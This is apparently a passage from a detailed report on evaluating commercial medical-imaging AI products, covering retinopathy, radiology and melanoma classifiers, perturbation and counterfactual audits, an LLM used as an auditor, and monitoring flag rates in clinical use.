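### When a human grade is the reference standard

These figures all assume that the programme's final grade is correct. Up to three people grade a visit. A more senior grader checks every visit in which the first grader finds retinopathy, but only 10% of those in which the first grader finds none. Statisticians call this partial verification. The first grader's opinion becomes the reference standard for the unchecked 90%.

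Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have referable disease, and the first grader sees no retinopathy in 50 of them. The 10% check finds about 5 of these, and the other 45 go into the records as healthy. The first grader seems to have caught 950 of 955 cases, or 99.5%, when the true figure is 95%.

As with other errors in the reference standard, hidden cases that the software catches count as false alarms, and those it misses are left out of the sensitivity calculation. If the software catches 900 of the 1,000 cases and misses all 45 hidden ones, its measured sensitivity is 94% instead of 90%.

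Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favours the first graders. They also checked the graders against those of another London programme, using eight years of visits with active proliferative disease. First graders had classified about 96% of these visits as referable in one programme and 97% in the other. The similar rates suggest that grading was consistent across the two programmes, but this check can't reveal cases that nobody in either programme noticed. The researchers cite earlier work in which human graders missed 2–4% of referable cases and 11% of mild ones, so the bias towards first graders is probably modest for serious disease and larger for mild disease.

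The reference standard also treats all referable cases alike, although some are much more urgent than others. The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the patients the software missed. Among 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 that the programme had referred urgently for retinopathy. Most of the other missed patients only needed new photographs within one to six months. Flagging everyone with poor eyesight, whatever the software's result, raised sensitivity for referable disease to at least 87% for every product.

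### Images that nobody can grade

Human graders could not grade about 5,600 of the London visits, and the sensitivities above exclude them. If these visits count as needing referral, sensitivity falls for every product. EyeArt's drops only from 98.2% to 97.8%, but MONA's drops from 84.2% to 75.2%, and to 59.1% in patients aged 75 or over.

These figures imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the visits that human graders found unreadable, and MONA about 36%. For the rest, MONA returned a negative result. Many of those results may have been correct, since software can sometimes read a photograph that a person cannot. But there are no diagnoses to check them against, and a patient with an unreadable photograph would normally be examined further.

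Ungradable images had an even larger effect on an earlier American study, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues' *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021). The researchers tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each company sent a computer with its software locked. The software returned 1 if the patient needed an eye examination because of retinopathy or unreadable images, and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the veterans' health service's original grades.

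Of the 8,465 visits that the original grades counted as needing referral, 3,861 were ungradable. An algorithm that caught every case of recorded retinopathy but flagged none of the ungradable visits would have had a sensitivity of only 54%. The low figures may therefore partly reflect disagreement about which photographs are readable, and the 51% does not show that one algorithm missed half of all retinopathy.

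The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta than in Seattle. When they cleared a patient, they were right 91–98% of the time in Atlanta, compared with 78–91% in Seattle. This difference has a similar explanation, at least in part. Staff in Atlanta routinely gave patients eye drops to widen their pupils, and retook poor photographs; 2.5% of visits there were ungradable. Staff in Seattle did not routinely use the drops, and 16.2% of visits were ungradable.

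Lee and colleagues partly attribute the difference in predictive values to prevalence, which they give as 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta. Those figures include ungradable visits. Without them, retinopathy was almost equally common, at 13.7% of visits in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. The patients also differed in ethnicity (49% were Black in Atlanta and 12% in Seattle), so the study can't separate the effects of eye drops, staff training and patient differences.

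The researchers also had experts regrade 735 visits without seeing the original grades. This gives a fairer comparison with the health service's graders, who had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only one algorithm did not differ significantly from them on either measure. Two had a higher sensitivity, 92.7%, but lower specificity. The worst result for patients was that algorithm A missed 11 of 43 cases of proliferative disease, a sensitivity of 74%, while the human graders missed none.

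The published confidence intervals for this comparison are too narrow. The paper reports a margin of ±1.4 percentage points for the graders' sensitivity, but its percentages are consistent with a total of 343 visits that needed referral, which should give a margin of about ±4 points. The finding that one algorithm matched the graders is therefore less certain than it looks.

A buyer could do little with these results, because the researchers had agreed not to reveal which company made each algorithm. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* lists the five companies as Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI. Outsiders still can't tell which of them made algorithm A, even though most of the algorithms were already in clinical use. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative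 validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to publishing a trial of cancer drugs without naming the drug that worked. Three of the companies later had their products tested in London under their own names.

### The same products in Tanzania

A study published in August 2026 allows a rare comparison of the same brands in two very different populations. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes how researchers ran four named products on images from 689 people with diabetes in the Kilimanjaro region, 379 of whom had referable disease. Graders trained in the English programme supplied the reference standard, and a senior grader settled disagreements. The table's sensitivity figures for both populations count ungradable images as needing referral.

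| Product | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Sensitivity, London | False alarms, Tanzania | False alarms, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remidio | 93.7% | 80.3% | 29.7% | 19.1% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | Not tested | 27.1% | Not tested |
| MONA | 89.5% | 75.2% | 23.2% | 13.5% |
| OphtAI | 83.9% | 83.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

Of the three products tested in both places, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity in London and the lowest in Tanzania. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since in Tanzania OphtAI missed 61 of 379 people and Remidio missed 24 of the same 379. A Tanzanian health service that chose between the two by their sensitivity in London would have picked OphtAI, which missed more patients but raised fewer false alarms.

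Sensitivities were probably higher in Tanzania partly because the disease there was more advanced. About a quarter of the referable cases were proliferative, compared with 8% in London, and severe disease is easier to detect. Three products detected all 93 proliferative cases and SELENA+ missed one. But severity does not explain why the products' ranking changed. The cameras differed, and the companies may have supplied different versions or thresholds.

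Finding the cause would require information that companies often do not disclose. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a test of Remidio's software in Liberia, notes that the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the software's training images are proprietary. The software also gave the researchers only a positive or negative result for retinopathy, at a threshold fixed in advance.

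The Tanzanian study included only 379 people with disease, too few to show which of several products with similar results is best, and the International Centre for Eye Health says that this was not the study's purpose. The study may still be more useful to a health service in the region than the much larger London study, because it used local patients and cameras.

### The vendors who stayed away

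Most companies declined these tests or never replied. Eight of 25 took part in the London study and five of 23 in the American one. In Tanzania, the researchers started with 26 systems and ended with four that met their criteria and whose makers agreed to publication. The American study hid the companies' names, which was supposed to encourage participation, but a smaller share took part than in the London study, which named them. Three studies in different countries are too few to show that anonymity makes no difference.

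The missing companies do not bias the results for a product that took part. EyeArt's sensitivity in London would have been the same if all 25 companies had joined. But the results are very weak evidence about the market as a whole. Six of the eight London products had a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease, so the share among all 25 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 17 would have reached that level, to 92%, if all of them would have.

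The products tested may be better than average. Fajtl and colleagues report that one reason companies gave for withdrawing was a lack of confidence that their software would perform well on the London images. Rudnicka and colleagues add that the companies that volunteered may have developed their software on similar populations. Companies also withdrew for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Some could not deliver in time, and one could not run its software offline. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were among the invited companies that did not take part, but their absence does not show that their products are poor.

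There can still be good practical reasons to reject a product that cannot run offline. Researchers choosing software for a separate trial in Tanzania needed a product that worked without the internet, because rural hospitals have limited access to it. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (2025), the country's privacy law also ruled out products that store images in the cloud.

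Cleland and colleagues want researchers to publish the list of companies they invited, and to include only those that agree to be named. They accept that this may put some companies off, and suggest that journals could press them to take part by insisting on named products, and health services by asking for such tests when they buy. Buyers probably have more influence than researchers, since a contract with a national screening programme is worth far more to a company than a favourable paper.

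### Radiology products tested with scores

Independent testers in radiology have sometimes had access to the models' scores, which let them distinguish a weak model from a badly placed threshold. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four products on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who could also see each patient's earlier and later scans, supplied the reference standard, and a third resolved disagreements.

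The four products were almost equally good at ranking patients for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97, but their sensitivities ranged from 62% to 95%. Most of that difference came from where the vendors had set their thresholds. With labels alone, it would have looked like a large difference in quality. A hospital with the least sensitive product might only have needed a different threshold.

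Another finding required only labels. Specificity for airspace disease (such as pneumonia) was 85–96% on X-rays with at most one abnormality, but 27–69% on X-rays with four or more. A test on mostly simple cases would therefore have made the software look much better than it would be on a ward of very sick patients.

Scores also let an auditor compare products at the same specificity, which the London researchers could not do with MONA and NEC. In *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment of Screening Mammograms* (2020), Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues compared three breast cancer screening products this way, using mammograms from 8,805 Swedish women, 739 of whom had cancer. They set each product's threshold so that its specificity matched that of the first radiologist to read the images, 96.6%. At that setting, one product caught 82%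 of cancers and the other two 67%, compared with 77% for the first radiologist and 80% for the second. The vendors were again anonymous.

The reference standard in this study was better than a human reading of the same image. The study counted a cancer if a pathologist confirmed it at screening or within 12 months, and counted a woman as healthy if she remained free of cancer for two years. Verification was still partial, because doctors mostly biopsy women whom radiologists have recalled. If the software flagged a slow-growing tumour that the radiologists had overlooked and that caused no symptoms within two years, the study would have counted a correct result as a false alarm.

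### Software alone and software in a clinic

All these studies ran software on stored images, and nobody treated a patient based on the results. In practice, a doctor or grader often acts on the software's answer, so the combined accuracy of the person and the software matters to patients.

Under the London proposal, humans would grade only the visits that the software flags. If the software catches 97% of proliferative cases and graders refer 96% of those they see, together they refer about 93%, provided that their errors are independent. If they tend to miss the same patients, the figure is closer to 96%. Filtering can't catch patients whom the graders would have missed, unless the smaller workload makes graders more careful. The argument for it is that it saves labour, but the London study did not measure how graders would behave once the software had removed most of the easy normal images.

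Using the software as a second reader can raise sensitivity. Salim and colleagues calculated that if a clinic acted on a positive result from either the best product or the first radiologist, sensitivity would be 88.6% and specificity 93.0%. This assumes that radiologists read a mammogram the same way whether or not they know the software's result.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gives good reason to doubt that radiologists will reliably catch software's mistakes. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The share of wrong suggestions was artificially high,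 so the results do not predict how often such errors happen in a clinic. They do show that wrong suggestions can lead radiologists to make mistakes they would probably not have made alone, which a test of the software on stored images would never detect.

A randomised trial can measure the combined effect, including what patients do afterwards. The trial in Tanzania compared AI-supported screening with the usual screening. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, patients in the AI group immediately received a referral decision and counselling. Patients in the other group often waited weeks for a phone call because a person first had to grade their images.

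The trial enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to a Xinhua report on 焦作网, *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026). Among those with confirmed referable disease, 35.9% in the AI group saw an eye specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the other group. The speed of the result and the conversation that followed probably explain more of this difference than the software's accuracy does, but the trial can't separate these effects. It also doesn't replace a test of sensitivity, since patients with a false negative result would have gone home reassured. Nearly two thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a specialist had still not seen one after eight weeks, which a test on stored images could not have shown.

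## Experiments that alter images or plant known faults

Rudnicka and colleagues suspected that cataracts and small pupils explained why retinopathy software did worse in the oldest patients. Their data could not confirm this, because older patients differ from younger ones in many other ways. An auditor can separate such causes by changing one feature of an image, for example by blurring a clear retinal photograph as a cataract would, and submitting both versions. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two labels comes from the blur.

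### Counting flips

Suppose an auditor suspects that a product misses disease in underexposed photographs. The auditor darkens 300 photographs, submits the original and darkened versions of each, and counts the flips, meaning the images whose label changes.

| | Darkened version flagged | Darkened version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 56 | 14 |
| Original not flagged | 4 | 226 |

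The number of flagged images falls from 70 to 60. The 282 images that keep their label reveal nothing about the direction of the effect, so McNemar's test uses only the 18 flips. If darkening did not push the answers either way, a flip would be as likely to lose a flag as to gain one. With b lost flags and c gained flags:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (14 − 4)² / 18 = 5.6

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, so this result is significant. An exact calculation is safer with so few flips. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time, still below 5%. An auditor needs at least six flips to reach significance with the exact calculation, and if there are only six, all must go in the same direction.

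Pairing makes the test much more powerful. If the auditor had darkened the photographs of 300 other patients instead, the comparison would be between 70 of 300 and 60 of 300, a gap that chance produces about a third of the time. For 80% power, the number of pairs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of images that lose their flag and p₂ is the share that gain one. If p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 1%, about 290 images are enough. Detecting the same 4-point fall in the flag rate, say from 24% to 20%, between two groups of different patients takes about 1,700 images per group.

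McNemar's test measures only the net effect. With nine flips in each direction, χ² would be zero even though exposure had changed the label for 18 patients, so an auditor should report both counts. A single flip proves that exposure can change the label if the software always returns the same label for the same file. The auditor can check this by submitting some files twice.

An auditor can count flips without diagnoses but needs diagnoses to interpret them. A lost flag is a new missed case if the patient is diseased and one fewer false alarm if the patient is healthy, so an auditor with diagnoses should run the test separately in each group. If the software can also return "ungradable", as EyeArt does, Bowker's test extends the same comparison to three or more possible results.

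### Changes that should not matter

A mole has no right way up, so rotating a photograph of one should not change the classifier's label, and neither should a slight change in brightness. But mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the chest, where a few people really have it, so a different label may be justified. The size of the change also matters, because an extreme alteration produces an image that no clinic would submit.

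The effect of a change can depend on how the software prepares an image before classifying it. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* compared four methods of preparation. At a low-contrast setting, the AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 with three of them and was 0.69 with the fourth. Vendors rarely publish their preparation methods, but an auditor can change the contrast and count how many labels flip without knowing the method.

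Hospitals often compress images to save storage. In *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) tested how compression affects EIRL X-ray Lung Nodule, a commercial product from the Japanese company LPIXEL. They used chest X-rays from 335 patients who had lung nodules removed by surgery. The software also returns a confidence score, but the researchers counted only whether it detected the nodule at the vendor's default threshold. The software found 188 nodules in the uncompressed images, 184 after compression to a tenth of the size and 175 after compression to a fiftieth.

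The drop from 188 to 175 was significant by Bowker's test, which is the same as McNemar's when there are only two answers. The same drop between two groups of different patients would have been well within chance. The drop from 188 to 184 was not significant, and Kohzai and colleagues conclude that tenfold compression is acceptable. Their paper gives totals, not the number of individual results that changed, but the test result implies a minimum. If only four results had changed, all for the worse, the drop would have been significant. At least six patients must therefore have received a different answer, and for some of them the new answer was better.

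The strongest compression also reduced false detections, from 13% to 10%. The software marked less overall, much as it would with a higher threshold.

An auditor can't tell by eye which changes are harmless. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, researchers converted digital pathology slides to another file format and saw no difference at the resolutions used for diagnosis, but AI models could distinguish the two versions. This doesn't prove that a diagnostic model would give different answers, but a hospital that changes its file format should resubmit a sample of old images to check.

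### Ink on the skin

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). They submitted the photographs to a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe.

| Images | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | Specificity | AUC |
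|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink caused a net 41 extra false alarms. The abstract does not report how many moles changed classification in each direction, but at most 17 could have stopped being flagged, so McNemar's statistic must be at least 22. This evidence is much stronger than a comparison of marked and unmarked moles from different patients could have provided, because doctors are more likely to mark a mole that worries them.

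The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The ink raised the scores of benign moles, but most melanomas still scored higher, so a higher threshold for marked images would have avoided many of the false alarms. An auditor with only the labels would have seen the false alarms but would not have learned that changing the threshold could prevent many of them.

Cropping removed the ink, but specificity rose well above its level in the unmarked photographs. Cropping must therefore have changed something else that affected the network, perhaps the surrounding skin or the size of the mole in the frame. An auditor who compared only the inked and cropped versions would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41. Winkler and colleagues suspected that many melanomas in the training images had carried ink, which would have led the network to associate ink with melanoma. The experiment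 supports the association but can't establish its origin.

Ink is one of several artefacts that an auditor could test. The dataset *DermArtifactDB* sorts the artefacts in public skin images into seven types: hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink and coloured patches. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Bissoto, Valle and Avila, who examined seven artefacts and concluded that methods for removing the resulting bias did not yet work.

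### Large effects that cause no flips

Suppose ink adds 1 to the logit of every image and the classifier flags scores above 0.5. A mole that scored 0.30 rises to 0.54 and is flagged. The score of a mole at 0.05 more than doubles, to 0.13, but the auditor sees no change because the mole is still not flagged. Only images that originally scored between 0.27 and 0.50 change labels.

The number of flips therefore depends on how many borderline images the auditor submits. If 2% of a clinic's images score between 0.27 and 0.50, the ink flips 2% of labels there. With the same software and ink, it might flip 10% at a clinic with more ambiguous moles. If no labels flip in 300 images, the true flip rate for such images is probably below 1%, but the software may still respond to the feature.

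Labels also cannot show a drop in score for an image that the classifier had not flagged before the alteration. The lung nodule software found only 8 of 46 faint "ground-glass" nodules in the uncompressed X-rays and 7 after compression. Compression may have lowered the scores of the other 38 considerably, but they would have stayed unflagged.

An auditor can partly get around this problem by making borderline images, for example by blending a flagged photograph of a mole into an unflagged photograph of plain skin in 128 steps. The auditor can find the step where the label changes in about seven queries by repeatedly halving the interval. The auditor then adds ink to every image in the series and repeats the search. If the flag persists for 90 steps instead of 60, the ink shifts the software's output towards a flag, even though the original photograph was flagged both with and without it.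 This works only if the label changes once along the series. Blended photographs are also unnatural, so the auditor would still have to confirm the effect in real ones.

### Changes that should matter

Software that detects disease should change its answer when the disease disappears from the image. If an auditor replaces a mole with the surrounding skin and the software still flags the photograph, something other than the mole must be responsible. Removing the mole without adding anything new is difficult. A black rectangle would hide it, but the software has probably never seen one on skin and might respond to the rectangle itself. The auditor can check for this by covering an equally large area of healthy skin in the same photographs and comparing how often the software's answer changes in each case.

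Adding a sign of disease, such as an irregular pigment network, is even harder, and an auditor may not know which signs to try. Researchers therefore use AI to make counterfactual images, which ideally differ from the originals only in the features that change the classifier's answer.

### An audit of five skin classifiers

The most thorough audit of this kind is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions: two from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and a smaller imitation of the model that won a 2020 competition.

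For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to alter photographs. The generator had to produce realistic images that received a requested score from the classifier, and it had to be able to turn them back into something close to the original photograph. It produced two versions of each lesion, one that the classifier classified as benign and one as malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking the generator's artifacts for features that affect the classifier's score.

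An earlier version of the method could also alter features that had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues changed the training so that it no longer encouraged such alterations. They also let the altered images differ more from the originals, until people could see the differences, so the size of the differences partly reflects the researchers' choice.

Two dermatologists then examined the pairs without knowing which classifier was used to make them or which version it classified as malignant. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and every difference they noticed. Altering 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers produced 960 pairs. At about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, examining them all would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

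They most often noted a difference in how dark the lesion was. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more likely to be melanoma, as a dermatologist would. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying skin scope. Its training data had included none of these images. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil over the lesion, both recognised signs of melanoma.

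Features outside the lesion also influenced the classifiers. Hair on the surrounding skin was usually associated with a benign answer in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with a malignant one in ordinary photographs. Pinker skin made some classifiers more likely to answer malignant and others less likely. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant answers in all five classifiers, most often in the competition-style model, whose training images showed only light skin. The dermatologists could not tell whether the generator had changed the skin tone or the lighting. Either would be worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

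The competition-style model also averages its results over eight flipped and rotated copies of each image, so rotating a photograph by a quarter turn should hardly change the result. An auditor who tested only rotation would have found the model very stable.

To check one finding directly, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 real dermoscopic images and measured the effect on each classifier's score. As the dermatologists had seen, a pinker tint pushed DeepDerm's scores towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The researchers could not reliably change most other features one at a time, so the findings about those features rest on the generated images.

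The audit can't explain how a classifier came to rely on a feature. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require the training images. The audit also missed any feature the dermatologists could not see or name, and how often they noticed a feature does not measure how strongly it affects the score.

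### Which steps need more than labels

DeGrave and colleagues had the weights of all five classifiers. They extracted the two apps' models from the Android installation files, downloaded the academic models and trained the competition-style model themselves. Other developers declined to share their weights, including the makers of ModelDerm, who withheld the latest version because they planned to sell it. Auditors also can't extract a model from an installation file when the software runs on a vendor's server.

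| Step | What the researchers used | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Train the generator | Scores and weights | Not possible in this form |
| Check that the two versions get opposite answers | Scores and threshold | Possible |
| Ask dermatologists what differs | Images | Possible |
| Shift the colours of real images | Scores | Possible, by counting flips |

The generator needs the weights because it learns from gradients, which indicate how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Labels provide no gradients, but an auditor could use them to train a copy of the product, as Raj and colleagues did with ultrasound classifiers, and then train the generator on the copy. The auditor would then submit the generated pairs to the real product and keep those that receive opposite labels. Some visible differences in those pairs might still affect only the copy's output,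 so this approach is better for suggesting what to test than for proving what changes the product's labels.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no generator. It starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. The method then covers parts of the diseased image and resubmits it many times to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the "diseased" label. Next, it shifts the pixels in a small area of the healthy image step by step towards the values in that set. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger area.

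At every stage the search checks only which class the classifier returns, so it would work with labels alone, given enough queries. The auditor could use any images that the product has flagged, without access to the training data. But a product with a quality filter might reject the partly covered images.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that two classifiers had classified as negative. The method changed the classification for 85% of the brain scans within a set limit on how different the new image could look, and for 67% of the skin images with a looser limit. Two methods that use generators needed much larger changes and sometimes replaced most of the picture.

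The altered area need not look like disease. The researchers consider this an advantage, since a meaningless patch that changes the label from "healthy" to "diseased" exposes a weakness, though perhaps one that no real patient's image would trigger. An auditor could look for a similar feature in real photographs and compare how often the classifier flags those with and without it. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the altered images useful.

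### Testing the audit on classifiers with known answers

An audit of a commercial product can produce a convincing but wrong explanation without anyone noticing. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested an audit method on classifiers whose correct explanation they knew. They trained a generator to make skin images with seven adjustable features from a checklist that dermatologists use. They increased each feature's setting from 0 to 1 and recorded how much the classifier's logit changed.

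They then trained control classifiers to recognise a single feature, such as dark pigmentation. If the method works, that feature should have the largest effect. They also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, and this classifier should show almost no effect. Before the first run, they wrote down how well the method had to do on these controls to count as valid.

The method identified pigmentation correctly in all four sets of test images, but it never identified the blue-white veil. The researchers traced much of this failure to the control classifier, which they had trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil ratings from the quarter with the lowest. Hardly any image showed a veil, so the two groups differed little in veil and much more in visible blood vessels and pigment networks. The classifier had apparently learned these other differences, and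 the method identified them. The generator's veil setting also worked poorly, so the control may not be the only cause.

For a fairer test, the researchers paired images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six. They trained 16 classifiers on such pairs, four for each of four features, and the method identified the right feature in all 16. This is good evidence for those four features, but the researchers designed the test after seeing the first one fail, and it covered only features that the generator could control reasonably well, which excluded the veil.

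They also repeated the test with a second model's ratings of the images. The method identified all 12 new controls for three of the features, but they had too few suitable images to test the fourth, regression (areas where a lesion has faded). TCAV, a rival method, succeeded with only 11 of the 16 original controls even though it uses the classifier's internal activations. Other versions of TCAV might do better.

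The researchers trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so none could have learned what a melanoma looks like. These classifiers still responded more than expected, and 13% of the tests on them found a significant positive effect. Under the rule for the matched controls, four of the 18 would have been accepted as pigmentation detectors. Any network that processes images will respond somewhat to darker pigment, and with enough generated images even a tiny consistent response becomes significant. Such a response also becomes significant in McNemar's test when an auditor submits thousands of pairs.

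The size of an effect is more informative. In 15 real melanoma classifiers, increasing pigmentation raised the logit by 3.12 on average, enough to raise a score from 0.05 to 0.54. After adjusting for how widely each classifier's logits vary, Rahman and colleagues found that this effect was about four times the average in the shuffled-label classifiers. The evidence for regression was weaker. Although its controls had passed the rule, its effect was hardly larger than the next feature's and did not reappear consistently in melanoma classifiers trained on another dataset.

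Even the pigmentation result does not isolate the effect of pigmentation, because the generator's pigmentation setting also changed other features, including the veil. Changing an image's overall colour while keeping the other settings fixed also moved the logit, by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, which agrees with DeGrave and colleagues' finding about colour balance.

### An AI system as the auditor

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, as the auditor. They trained eight models on patient records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some contained a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time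 since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones had a flaw. It wrote short programs that sent made-up patients to the model and collected the predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the weakest risk factor. Repeated runs on the same model always gave the same result, so the 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% is based on 24 flaws rather than 72 independent runs.

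A script the researchers wrote for this task found all 24. It had an advantage because the researchers knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, but the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of problem. Neither result shows how well an auditor would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check that the researchers had set in advance. In 412 of these, the classifier behaved as described, but the effect was too small to pass. Another 79 held only for some patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something that the researchers could not find in the classifier.

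In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first in the list. This ranking is less helpful for auditing a real product, where the auditor doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. In 21 of the 24 runs on unflawed models, GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those runs. A hospital that used such an auditor would need a separate program to test each report before anyone acted on it.

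Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small neural networks. Its description of them then explained 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, only slightly more than the 94.7% it explained with queries alone.

### What a label-only version on images would need

Both studies used scores rather than labels. Rahman and colleagues measured changes in the logit, and the tool in the stroke study returned log-odds, which are the same quantity. The stroke models also used tabular data, with 25 named inputs such as age and blood pressure, so GPT-6 Astra could change a patient's age from 69 to 70, keep everything else fixed, and immediately see the prediction jump. An image has no "age" input, and the label would change only for patients near the threshold. The 96% figure therefore does not estimate how well an AI system would audit a retinopathy product from its labels.

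A comparable experiment on images would start with classifiers that contain known faults. The researchers could, for example, add 1 to the logit whenever a ruler appears beside a mole, then apply the threshold and return only the label. They would also need copies without the faults, to count false reports, and would need to include some kinds of fault they had not announced. To narrow the confidence interval, they should add more flawed classifiers rather than more runs on each.

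The auditor would need photographs of the same moles with and without a ruler, or a way to add a realistic ruler to existing photographs. If the ruler caused 5% of images to gain a flag and 1% to lose one, the 290 pairs calculated earlier would usually be enough to detect the effect. A fault that affected patients over 80 would be harder to find, because the auditor can't change a patient's age between photographs. The auditor would have to compare different people, as in a fairness audit, and would need enough confirmed diagnoses in each group.

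Shuffled-label classifiers would again provide a baseline. In the melanoma study, the logits of the original shuffled-label classifier varied so little that its effects looked negligible until the researchers adjusted for scale. Labels would avoid this problem because they do not depend on the scale of the logits. The researchers could set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of images, then compare flips directly.

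Researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a difference in flips counts as a fault, and check each reported fault on images the auditor had not used to find it. An AI auditor could propose the changes to test, while an ordinary script submits the pairs and counts the flips.

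## Monitoring a product in use without confirmed diagnoses

Once a hospital starts using a product routinely, the product generates new labels every day, but confirmed diagnoses come late or only for some patients. In the meantime, the patients, scanners or software may change. Researchers call such a change drift if it may alter performance. The easiest way to watch for drift is to count how many patients the product flags.

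### What a change in the flag rate can mean

The formula for the flag rate, introduced earlier, contains three quantities that the hospital can't observe directly:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

With a prevalence of 10% and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the product correctly flags 9% of all patients and wrongly flags another 9%, so the flag rate is 18%. If the flag rate rises to 22%, prevalence may have risen to 15% while the product works as well as before, or specificity may have fallen to about 86%, increasing false alarms by almost half. The labels alone can't distinguish between these explanations or a combination of them. A change in sensitivity alone can't explain the rise, because even perfect sensitivity would raise the flag rate only to 19%.

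The flag rate is a poor guide to missed disease. At a prevalence of 10% and a specificity of 90%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would triple the number of patients with the disease whom the product misses, but lower the flag rate only from 18% to 16%. The flag rate would stay at 18% if sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity to about 89%, because the additional false positives would offset the missed cases. At a prevalence of 1%, with specificity still at 90%, the same fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would lower the flag rate only from 10.8% to 10.6%.

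A hospital that trusts its figures for sensitivity and specificity can turn the formula around:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

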